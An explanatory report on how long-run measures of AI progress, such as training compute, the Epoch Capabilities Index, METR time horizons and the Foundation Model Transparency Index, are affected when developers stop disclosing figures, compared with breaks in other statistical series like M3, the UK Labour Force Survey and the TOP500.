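# Keeping long-run measures of AI progress going when developers change what they disclose

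## Which long-run measures exist and what they depend on

Long-run measures of AI progress track, over years, what goes into building AI systems and how well those systems perform. Some count inputs, such as the number of calculations used to train a model. Others record results, such as a score on a standard test or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Researchers outside the AI companies compile most of the well-known measures. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps public databases on models, chips and data centres, and METR, also a nonprofit, tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own.

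These compilers depend on companies that mostly have no obligation to give them data. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, decides what to publish about its models and who may run them. Developers have recently stopped publishing some of the facts that older measures used, and have begun publishing other figures based on their own definitions. Whoever maintains a measure then has to leave a gap, estimate the missing value or change the method. Each choice affects whether this year's figure can still be compared with one from five years ago.

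### Series and breaks

A series is the same quantity measured repeatedly over time by a stated method. Under the OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007), a guide for national statistical offices, a series is continuous only if every value is produced using the same definitions, classifications and processes. A break is a point where a change of method, definition, coverage or source means later values cannot be compared with earlier ones.

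A change of method can create a false jump in growth or hide a slowdown. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, from 100 to 200 to 400, but in the third year the people compiling the figures switch to a method that gives figures 30 percent too high. They publish 100, 200 and 520, so the quantity appears to have grown 2.6 times in the third year instead of 2. If they keep using the new method, the fourth figure is 1,040 and measured growth returns to 2 times, but the level stays 30 percent too high. If the quantity had really grown only 1.54 times in the third year, to 308, the new method would have given about 400, and growth would have appeared not to slow.

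The OECD handbook uses the term "series break" only for changes in measurement, not for jumps caused by real events such as a new tax or a war. The distinction is important for AI measures because models sometimes improve suddenly, and on a chart a real improvement looks like a change of method. Many changes in method are harmless, though, and statistical offices often alter questionnaires and registers with no visible effect on the figures.

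Most breaks in official statistics come from changes made by the office that compiles them, usually on purpose. The exceptions occur when an office takes its data from someone else's administrative records, which a change in the law or a company merger can alter without the office's consent. Almost every AI measure similarly depends on data that someone else controls.

### The terms behind the measures

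A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its dataset is the text it learns from, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). This total differs from the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise, which measures speed. Epoch AI uses Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, as its worked example because Meta documented it unusually well. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

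Training an AI model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), this second stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

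Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining alone. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 2 and 4 in these cases, so log-perplexity equals the loss.

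A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure AI models, though *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford text, warns that designers often build them with no formal notion of validity, reliability or calibration. Once the best models score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them, and a long-run series needs a harder test.

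### The measures themselves

Training compute is the longest-running input measure. Epoch AI's database goes back to 1950 and counts pretraining and later fine-tuning together. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly five times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. The database also records parameter count and dataset size, but their recent history is less useful. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but frontier developers stopped reporting theirs over that time. The flat trend may therefore reflect changes in who reports more than the size of the largest models.

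Single benchmark scores are the simplest measure of results, but they become outdated quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to last longer. It uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks into one capability score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none released before 2023. The scale is set by convention. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. A 20-point difference is therefore equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and "twice as capable" has no meaning on this scale. The growth factors in the invented example above suit compute, which has a true zero, but not the ECI.

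A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in far less time than a human expert. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By November, METR staff described the abilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

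Developers have long used pretraining loss internally but rarely share it, so the public series is very new. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for developers. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve twelve days later. An important limitation of the measure is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

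Two other kinds of series track companies and the effects of their products more than the models. Company transparency indices score developers against a checklist of things they could publish. Incident counts tally reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

### What each measure depends on

The table groups the measures by what they mainly depend on: facts only the developer has, access to the model, or evidence anyone can gather from outside.

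| Measure | Main dependence | What the compiler needs | What can interrupt or break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, dataset size | Developer's facts | The developer's own statement | The developer stops publishing |
| Pretraining loss | Developer's facts | The model as it stood before reinforcement learning, run on the same unseen text each time | A new test text, or an end to publication |
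| Company transparency indices | Developer's facts | Public documents and a fixed checklist | A revised checklist; silence only lowers the score |
| Benchmark scores | Access to the model | A working model and questions it has not trained on | Withdrawal of the model, leaked or faulty questions, scores near 100 percent |
| ECI | Access to the model | At least four usable benchmark scores per model | Loss of benchmarks, or a new statistical method |
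| Time horizons | Access to the model | Private tasks and the times human experts took on them | Models that outgrow the tasks |
| Training compute | Outside evidence, plus any figures the developer gives | Facts about chips, running time or model size | Loss of the facts that estimates start from |
| Computing capacity and spending | Outside evidence | Satellite images, building permits, chip sales, company accounts | Rented or shared capacity that is hard to assign to one company |
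| Incident counts | Outside evidence | Reports from the press, users and companies | A change in what people report or in what counts as an incident |

Several rows belong partly to more than one group. Training compute is in the outside group because a compiler can often estimate it when the developer does not disclose it. But the estimates need some information to start from, and Epoch AI has a value for only 38 percent of the 3,731 models in its database. Epoch AI can seldom work out parameter counts from outside, yet it has them for 64 percent of the models because the makers of many smaller and open models still publish them.

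The ECI also depends on developers more than its place in the table suggests. Of its 59 benchmarks, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses scores reported by developers for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), so the early part of the index probably depends most on self-reported scores. The benchmarks and the method can also change. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43 percent in the easier tiers of its first version. Epoch AI now rescales the old scores and uses the second version wherever a model has been tested on both. On 4 November 2026 it also moved the whole index to a new statistical model, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

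Anyone can pay to query a public model, but METR also has to keep its tasks private, so to test an open model it must find a hosting company that retains none of the data. It runs each task six times and checks the results for cheating, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. This limits how many models it can cover. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point the list had no value for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Such gaps can arise without any secrecy, because the team is small and models are released often.

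Epoch AI gathers evidence from outside the developers, tracking data centres through satellite images and permits, and chips through sales figures. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use. These figures show what a company could train, but the developer holds the information on how much of that capacity went into any one model.

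The set of measures that only a developer can produce is growing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It presents them as a way to give the public a view into the companies. Each could become a long-run series, but so far each covers only one company at one point in time.

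### Who uses the long runs

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models a rule covers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that some regulatory frameworks set a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP. When frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs go from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four years, so a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI projects how many models would exceed a given threshold up to 2030. The projections cover only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, and for thresholds far below the frontier the true number could easily be four times higher. A break in the compute series would move models across a threshold without any change in the models. For example, a method that overestimates compute by 30 percent would put a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP above 10²⁶.

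Compute can also become a poor indicator of what the rule is meant to catch. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, thought this looked like bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair reading, but nobody outside the company can check it for each model.

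Forecasters extrapolate these measures, and at least one safety judgment rests partly on such an extrapolation. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended its time-horizon trend six months ahead on deliberately aggressive assumptions. It concluded that further development would pose low risk from the threats it studies if trends held, but said it could not rule out a sharp departure from the trend. A hidden break in the series would directly affect such judgments.

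Long-run measures have recently been proposed as a basis for limits on AI development. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor their models has caught up. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback, which follows from the gap between GPT-4o and o3, is that a cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, as Lorica relates.

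The most contested use of these measures is judging whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, lists detecting rapid acceleration among the method's uses, along with forecasting and estimating algorithmic progress. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and time horizons 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later data. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built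 from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Three out of four is weaker support than it sounds, because the measures draw on much of the same evidence. The ECI's 59 current inputs include METR's time horizons, several of the mathematics tests and WeirdML, so a fault in one benchmark could affect more than one measure.

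The ECI shows a speed-up in 2024, but OpenAI's pretraining loss shows one almost two years later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Both dates could be right, because the 2024 speed-up coincided with a shift toward reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

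## Checking what developers still disclose

The maintainer of a long-run measure can audit its inputs to check whether it can continue. For each fact the measure needs, the maintainer records the last value disclosed, which developer disclosed it and for which model, and what the measure now uses instead. The current substitute is the easiest of these to get wrong, because a missing value doesn't always leave a visible gap. A chart of whatever figures developers still report looks complete even after the largest developers have stopped reporting.

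### An audit of four inputs

Leading developers once published most of these details about their models: parameter count, dataset size, training duration and training compute. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

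For each input, the table tracks what one developer disclosed about its main models. A full audit needs a row for every developer, because developers stop disclosing at different times. The two rows on AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, draw on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which compared the company's disclosures in 2024 and 2025.

| Input | Last value on record | Who disclosed it | What changed | What stands in now |
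|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 175 billion | OpenAI, for GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI withheld it for GPT-4 | Nothing for closed models; the trend rests on other developers' models |
| Dataset size | 1.2 trillion tokens | AI21 Labs, for Jurassic-2 (2024) | AI21 Labs gave no figure for Jamba 1.6 | Nothing; the published model does not reveal it |
| Training duration | 64 days | Google, for PaLM (2022) | Google gave no figure for Gemini 2.5 | Total chip-hours, where a developer gives them |
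| Training compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | AI21 Labs, for Jurassic-2 (2024) | AI21 Labs gave no figure for Jamba 1.6 | An outside estimate, if enough other facts are public |

Disclosed values need checking too. Writer, a US company that sells models to businesses, reported in 2024 that it had used 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours and 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) repeats these figures without comment. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days make 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the stated total. The larger number is probably right, because it implies that each chip ran at about 40 percent of its top speed, which is ordinary. The smaller one implies 80 percent, which would be exceptional.

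Some developers withdraw only part of a figure, so a yes-or-no column is too crude. In 2024, Meta disclosed both the type and the number of its chips, 16,000 A100s. For Llama 4, in 2025, it disclosed 7.38 million chip-hours on the newer H100 but not the number of chips. That is enough to estimate compute but not duration, since the same total would take about 19 days on 16,000 chips and 10 days on 32,000. AI21 Labs likewise went from an exact count of two chip types to "about 1,500 processors" with a rough split between makers.

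Developers usually publish these facts in a model card, which describes a model's properties, tests and limits, or in a longer technical report, but sometimes the whole document is missing. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments to release them. An audit should distinguish late documents from missing ones and record the date on which each value appeared, since a late value can still be added to the series. For newer models, Free Systems' website *Model Cards* presents the cards as a comparable set, which helps to show what developers changed from one generation to the next.

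### What the missing values do to the trends

Reported parameter counts rose steeply until 2022 and then levelled off near one trillion as frontier developers stopped disclosing them. The series has no gap to show that their models are missing, and Stanford HAI thinks it probably understates the real growth. Dataset size and training duration have the same weakness. The last leading models with known values used tens of trillions of tokens and trained for more than 100 days.

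Training code has become scarcer too. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, developers released 80 without their training code and only 4 with fully open code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The count covers only models that Epoch AI judges notable, for example because they set a record or attracted many citations. It uses Epoch AI's database as it stood on 12 February 2026, and a later count for the same year may differ because Epoch AI keeps adding old and new models. An audit should therefore note the date of the data beside every figure it takes from a live database.

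For training compute, Stanford HAI can use outside estimates instead, which have kept rising. It says the recent comparison between US and Chinese models is uncertain because US developers haven't reported their figures directly.

Compute estimates are also becoming scarcer for the newest models, where they are most needed. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) writes that on the compute chart at Our World in Data, a statistics website where she works, figures from the companies are rare, estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of the models have no value. On her timeline of leading models, no company had reported its compute directly, and almost none of the models from the past year had even a rough estimate. The long-run growth rate may remain usable for a while because it is based on many older models, but there is now very little data behind the newest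 part of the curve.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks what companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models adapted to many uses. Researchers from Stanford and several other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators for its main model, with one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

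Two researchers score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89 percent of the scores before discussing the rest. The companies then see their scores and can correct the record or disclose more. This step raised the 2025 average by almost 10 points.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds to 41. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They earned 15 percent of the available points for the properties of their data and 26 percent for compute. Five of the 13 companies disclosed the size of their training dataset, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for the final training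 run.

A total score is little help in judging whether a particular series can continue. Anthropic had the fourth-highest total, 46, but scored no points for compute or data properties. Scores on individual indicators are therefore more useful for an audit than the ranking.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average fell from 58 to 40, but all three editions of the index differ in ways that affect the average, so the scores are not directly comparable. However, a chapter highlight in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the three averages under the statement that AI companies "grew less transparent this year".

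| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Researchers' own search | Companies' reports | 7 companies' reports, 6 by the researchers |
| Lowest and highest score | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Average, all companies | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Average, the six companies in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

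The change in companies explains much of the fall. Five developers from the 2024 edition did not return and, judging by the published averages, they had a mean score of about 63. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. This turnover would have lowered the index even if no company had changed its behaviour.

Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average fell by 10.8 points in 2025, against 17.2 for the index as a whole, so a little under two-thirds of the fall remains when the comparison is limited to these six. Meta lost 29 points, and the other five lost about 7 on average. These figures use scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta. One passage in the 2025 paper gives 43 and 28, but those scores don't reproduce the published average.

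The result depends on which companies the comparison includes, because when there are so few, one or two can move the average a long way. Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only 6.1 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The three companies added to this comparison are IBM, which gained 31 points, Writer, which gained 16, and Mistral, which lost 37.

Even when the same companies are compared, their scores can change between editions because the questions changed. The 2025 edition made several indicators stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources, and can earn a point for environmental impact by naming the cloud provider that holds the information. Together,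 these changes could raise or lower scores. They could explain the entire drop for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs, which lost between 2 and 9 points.

The evidence that companies really are disclosing less is stronger for Meta and OpenAI. On the few indicators that stayed the same, Wan and colleagues found facts that companies had disclosed in 2024 and withheld a year later. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure, and gave a much less detailed account of how it enforces its usage rules. Meta stopped disclosing the stages of its training process and the purpose of each stage. Mistral's case is harder to judge because anyone could download its main model in 2024, but its main model in 2025 was closed.

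Who prepares the report also affects the score. Companies that submitted their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled from public sources averaged 25. Some of that gap arises because companies that refuse to take part tend to disclose less. But companies that prepare their own reports can also add facts that were not public before, while researchers can only use what is already public. Mistral and Anthropic stopped submitting their own reports in 2025, so the researchers compiled them instead.

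The same effect inflated the rise from 2023 to 2024. The indicators did not change that year, but the researchers stopped searching for public information and asked companies for reports instead. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that newly disclosed information added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, about two-thirds of the total rise. The improvement was real, since the information did become public, but much of it happened because the researchers asked, and it depended on companies continuing to answer. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

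### Why developers withhold figures

Competition is the main reason developers give. In the 2025 index, Anthropic's entries describe the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argues that training compute and parameter counts, combined with facts about a model's design and data, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. It also worries that someone who knew its training data could tamper with the sources. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their data.

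Google is right that these figures are more informative together than separately. For a conventional language model, training compute is roughly six times the parameter count multiplied by the number of training tokens, so anyone with two of these numbers can estimate the third. For example, the 2024 figures from AI21 Labs, 1.2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would imply about 83 billion parameters.

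The argument is weaker against publishing compute alone, because the same total could come from a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. Ritchie asks for this figure, arguing that companies already know it, since regulators require it, and could publish it the same day. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) goes further and argues that publication should be compulsory. Without the figure, outsiders can't tell how much progress comes from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* makes the same case to researchers and adds that compute figures would help people forecast new abilities. Google's concern should also fade as a model ages, and values can be added to a long-run series a year or two late.

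One reader objected to Ritchie that companies may not count FLOP in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that large developers set up, has already published an *Issue Brief* with guidance on measuring training compute. Google endorses the Forum's method but still does not publish the results.

Wan and colleagues reply to the competition argument by noting that IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. They conclude that disclosure is largely a company's choice. IBM's score shows that disclosure is possible, but not that a frontier developer would lose as little by it as IBM did. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about 10 million dollars. Its rivals have much more to lose, and the developers whose models probably used the most compute disclose the least.

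Eight of the 13 companies describe their measures against model theft well enough to earn the point, though companies might be expected to keep these secret. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security when they withhold other facts.

### Where disclosure has grown

Developers have only recently disclosed some of this information. Of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would secure their models, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the later disclosures. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations that shows what people use its models for. IBM now gives enough detail about its training data for outsiders to replicate it.

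Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its parameter count is public, but its training data usually isn't. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A parameter series can therefore continue for open models after the matching dataset series has stopped.

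The internal figures that frontier developers began to publish in 2026 don't replace what they stopped publishing. For example, Anthropic's breakdown of computing power can't fill a column of FLOP values, because it gives shares of an undisclosed total. The company's statement that most of its 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP is more useful for a compute series, but it only gives an upper limit for an unnamed group of models. To record that limit until the company says more, a database has to store ranges and notes on which models they might cover, rather than one number per model.

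## How other statistical series broke or ended

An official statistical series can fail if it loses a producer willing to publish it, people willing to supply the data, staff to collect it, steady support or freedom from interference. Planned changes of method, such as the replacement of the LIBOR interest rate, are different because the old and new versions usually run side by side for a time. The six series described here had no such overlap.

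### The producer stops: the M3 money measure

M3 was the Federal Reserve's broadest measure of the US money supply. It consisted of M2, which covers cash and ordinary bank accounts, plus four kinds of money held mostly by large institutions: large time deposits, institutional money market funds, repurchase agreements (short-term loans secured on bonds) and Eurodollars (dollar deposits outside the United States). On 10 November 2005 the Fed announced that it would stop publishing M3 on 23 March 2006, giving users 19 weeks' warning, the longest of the six cases.

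The Federal Reserve discontinued M3 after judging that it cost more than it was worth. M3 appeared to add nothing about economic activity beyond what M2 already showed, and it had played no part in monetary policy for many years (*Discontinuance of M3*, 2005). The Federal Reserve (2006) also ended a bank report that supplied the Eurodollar figures, and estimated that this would save the private sector 1,872 hours a year. That is roughly one full-time job, but the report was only one of the sources behind M3.

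Critics could point out that M3 was growing faster than M2. In the year to the end of December 2005, M3 grew 8.1 percent and M2 only 4.1 percent, according to The Capital Spectator's *M3–THE FINALS DAYS* (2006), a post on a financial blog. This doesn't refute the Fed's argument that the extra movement in M3 gave little information about the economy. But people who followed M3 to watch borrowing between financial institutions lost the components they cared about most.

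Some of them turned to Shadowstats, a private website that went on estimating M3. According to the Mises Institute, a critic of the Fed, the site's figures showed M3 growth falling quickly from early 2008 as the market for repurchase agreements cooled, months before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. If the estimates were right, M3 would have been a useful warning, but there was no longer an official figure to check them against.

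FRED, an online archive of economic data, still holds the Fed's old M3 series, which ends at 10,276.1 billion dollars in February 2006 (*M3 (DISCONTINUED)*, 2006). The Fed kept publishing figures for money market funds and large time deposits in other tables, so users could rebuild part of M3. They couldn't rebuild all of it, because the Fed stopped publishing figures for repurchase agreements and Eurodollars as part of its money statistics.

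### Respondents stop answering: the UK Labour Force Survey

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses the Labour Force Survey to estimate how many people are employed, unemployed, or neither working nor looking for work. The survey's response rate fell below 15 percent in 2023, from 48 percent a decade earlier, according to Reuters' *UK regulator raises concerns about labour data quality*. The ONS had also replaced face-to-face interviews with telephone calls during the Covid-19 pandemic and continued with calls afterwards.

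A falling response rate degrades a series gradually. The sample shrinks, so the estimates become noisier, and the people who still answer may differ from those who don't. Somebody has to decide when the figures are no longer good enough. Response had been falling for ten years when the Office for National Statistics saw the data for August 2023 and suspended the estimates due that October. It gave users one day's notice, announcing on 23 October that the next day's release would contain a substitute, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* (2023).

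To build the substitute, the ONS took the level from the last survey results it trusted and updated it using growth rates from payroll tax records and the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. If the survey had counted 33 million people in work and payroll employment then fell by 0.1 percent, the new estimate would be 32.967 million. The method assumes that employment among people outside the payroll, such as the self-employed, changes at the same rate as among employees. The tax data were also subject to revision. FE News' *October Labour Market 2023* (2023) reported that, in the same release, the ONS revised the August fall in payroll employment from 1,000 to 8,000.

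The new headline unemployment estimates were close to the old ones, but the detail disappeared. The ONS published only three figures, with nothing on different groups of workers, so the Institute for Employment Studies, a research organisation, dropped its usual analysis that month (*October Labour Market Statistics*, 2023). Reuters noted that the figures also no longer showed why people were out of work, while the Bank of England was trying to judge how fast the economy was slowing.

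The regulator reviewed the change within three weeks and told the ONS that it should have explained it better. The ONS brought back face-to-face interviews and, on 5 February 2024, reintroduced the survey estimates using newer UK population figures (McKeown 2024, *How ONS is improving the Labour Force Survey*). It had meanwhile been developing a replacement survey, but the switch slipped from mid-2025 to perhaps 2027. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* quotes an ONS warning that improvements to the old survey, whose decline had already disrupted the estimates, might themselves make them less stable.

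### Suppliers stop submitting: the TOP500

The TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, is the closest of the six cases to AI measurement. A small group of specialists has published it twice a year since June 1993. According to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*, they started it because older statistics counted machines by manufacturer, which became less informative as the gap between large and small machines widened.

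TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on the Linpack benchmark, in which they solve a very large set of linear equations. Its rules require high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic and about two-thirds of *n*³ operations for *n* equations, and they forbid mathematical shortcuts that would reduce the work. LineShine, a Chinese machine that leads the current list, solved about 37.6 million equations. That takes 3.6 × 10²² operations, or four and a half hours at its measured speed. These strict rules make scores from different years largely comparable.

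The weak point is that owners choose whether to run the test and submit the result. The organisers verify a random sample of entries by contacting their sites, and may remove any machine. They also exclude computers assembled only to win a place, and limit how many machines a manufacturer can enter from its own premises. None of these checks can reveal a machine whose owner never submitted it.

Chinese owners began withholding their fastest machines from the TOP500 list without announcing it, and accounts differ on when. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the change to around 2021, after the US government placed trade restrictions on the Sunway supercomputer centre in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates it to 2023. Both could be right, because owners seem to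 have stopped submitting the leading machines first and the ordinary ones later. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, said Chinese researchers had told him they weren't allowed to submit.

The total number of Chinese machines on the list was a poor early sign that new ones were missing, because an old machine stays on the list until enough faster ones push it off. When Dongarra complained that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys", China still had more entries than any other country, as Chik reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. The count then fell from 134 in June 2023 to 104 that November, 80 in June 2024 and 62 in November 2024. The number of new entries was a better early sign. China reported none in June 2024, according to TOP500's *Frontier keeps top spot, but Aurora officially becomes the second exascale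 machine*.

Scientific papers described work on two Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, that had never appeared on the TOP500 list. Dongarra knew from such papers that the machines existed and performed well, but he had no official score to enter. China's own list of its 100 fastest computers didn't provide the missing scores. According to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*, the 2024 edition contained no new systems and none of the country's known exascale machines, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations a second.

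The missing entries were easy to mistake for a real decline. Hsiao, in *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*, described the fall from 134 machines to 62 as a sharp downturn in the country's capabilities. US restrictions on the manufacturer Inspur may well have reduced the number of machines China built, but the list doesn't show how much of the fall came from those restrictions and how much from owners' decisions not to submit.

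In June 2026 LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place, with 2.198 exaflop/s (1 exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations a second) (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)). China's fastest listed machine had been Sunway TaihuLight, at 0.093 exaflop/s, so the country's top score on the list rose 24-fold in six months. Real progress was more gradual, since OceanLight and Tianhe-3 came between the two machines and work on LineShine's hardware had started in 2023.

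The new entry also distorted the list's total. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s between November 2025 and June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine's score equals nearly 60 percent of that increase. If its owner had not reported the machine, the list would have shown much slower growth in the world's computing power, even though the machine would still have been running.

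China's return to the list was selective. Experts interviewed by Reuters thought China wanted recognition for designing its own chips, and LineShine contains no US parts that Washington could cut off. Even so, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), the maker and exact model of its processor remain undisclosed. By November 2026 no other large Chinese machine had joined the list. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing, so the gap in the historical record remains.

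The second gap, which matters more for AI, is that most cloud companies don't take part. Microsoft entered Eagle in November 2023, and it reached third place with 561.2 petaflop/s. By June 2026 it had dropped to seventh with the same score, and it was the only machine from a cloud company in the top ten. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine wouldn't make the top five if the other cloud companies took part.

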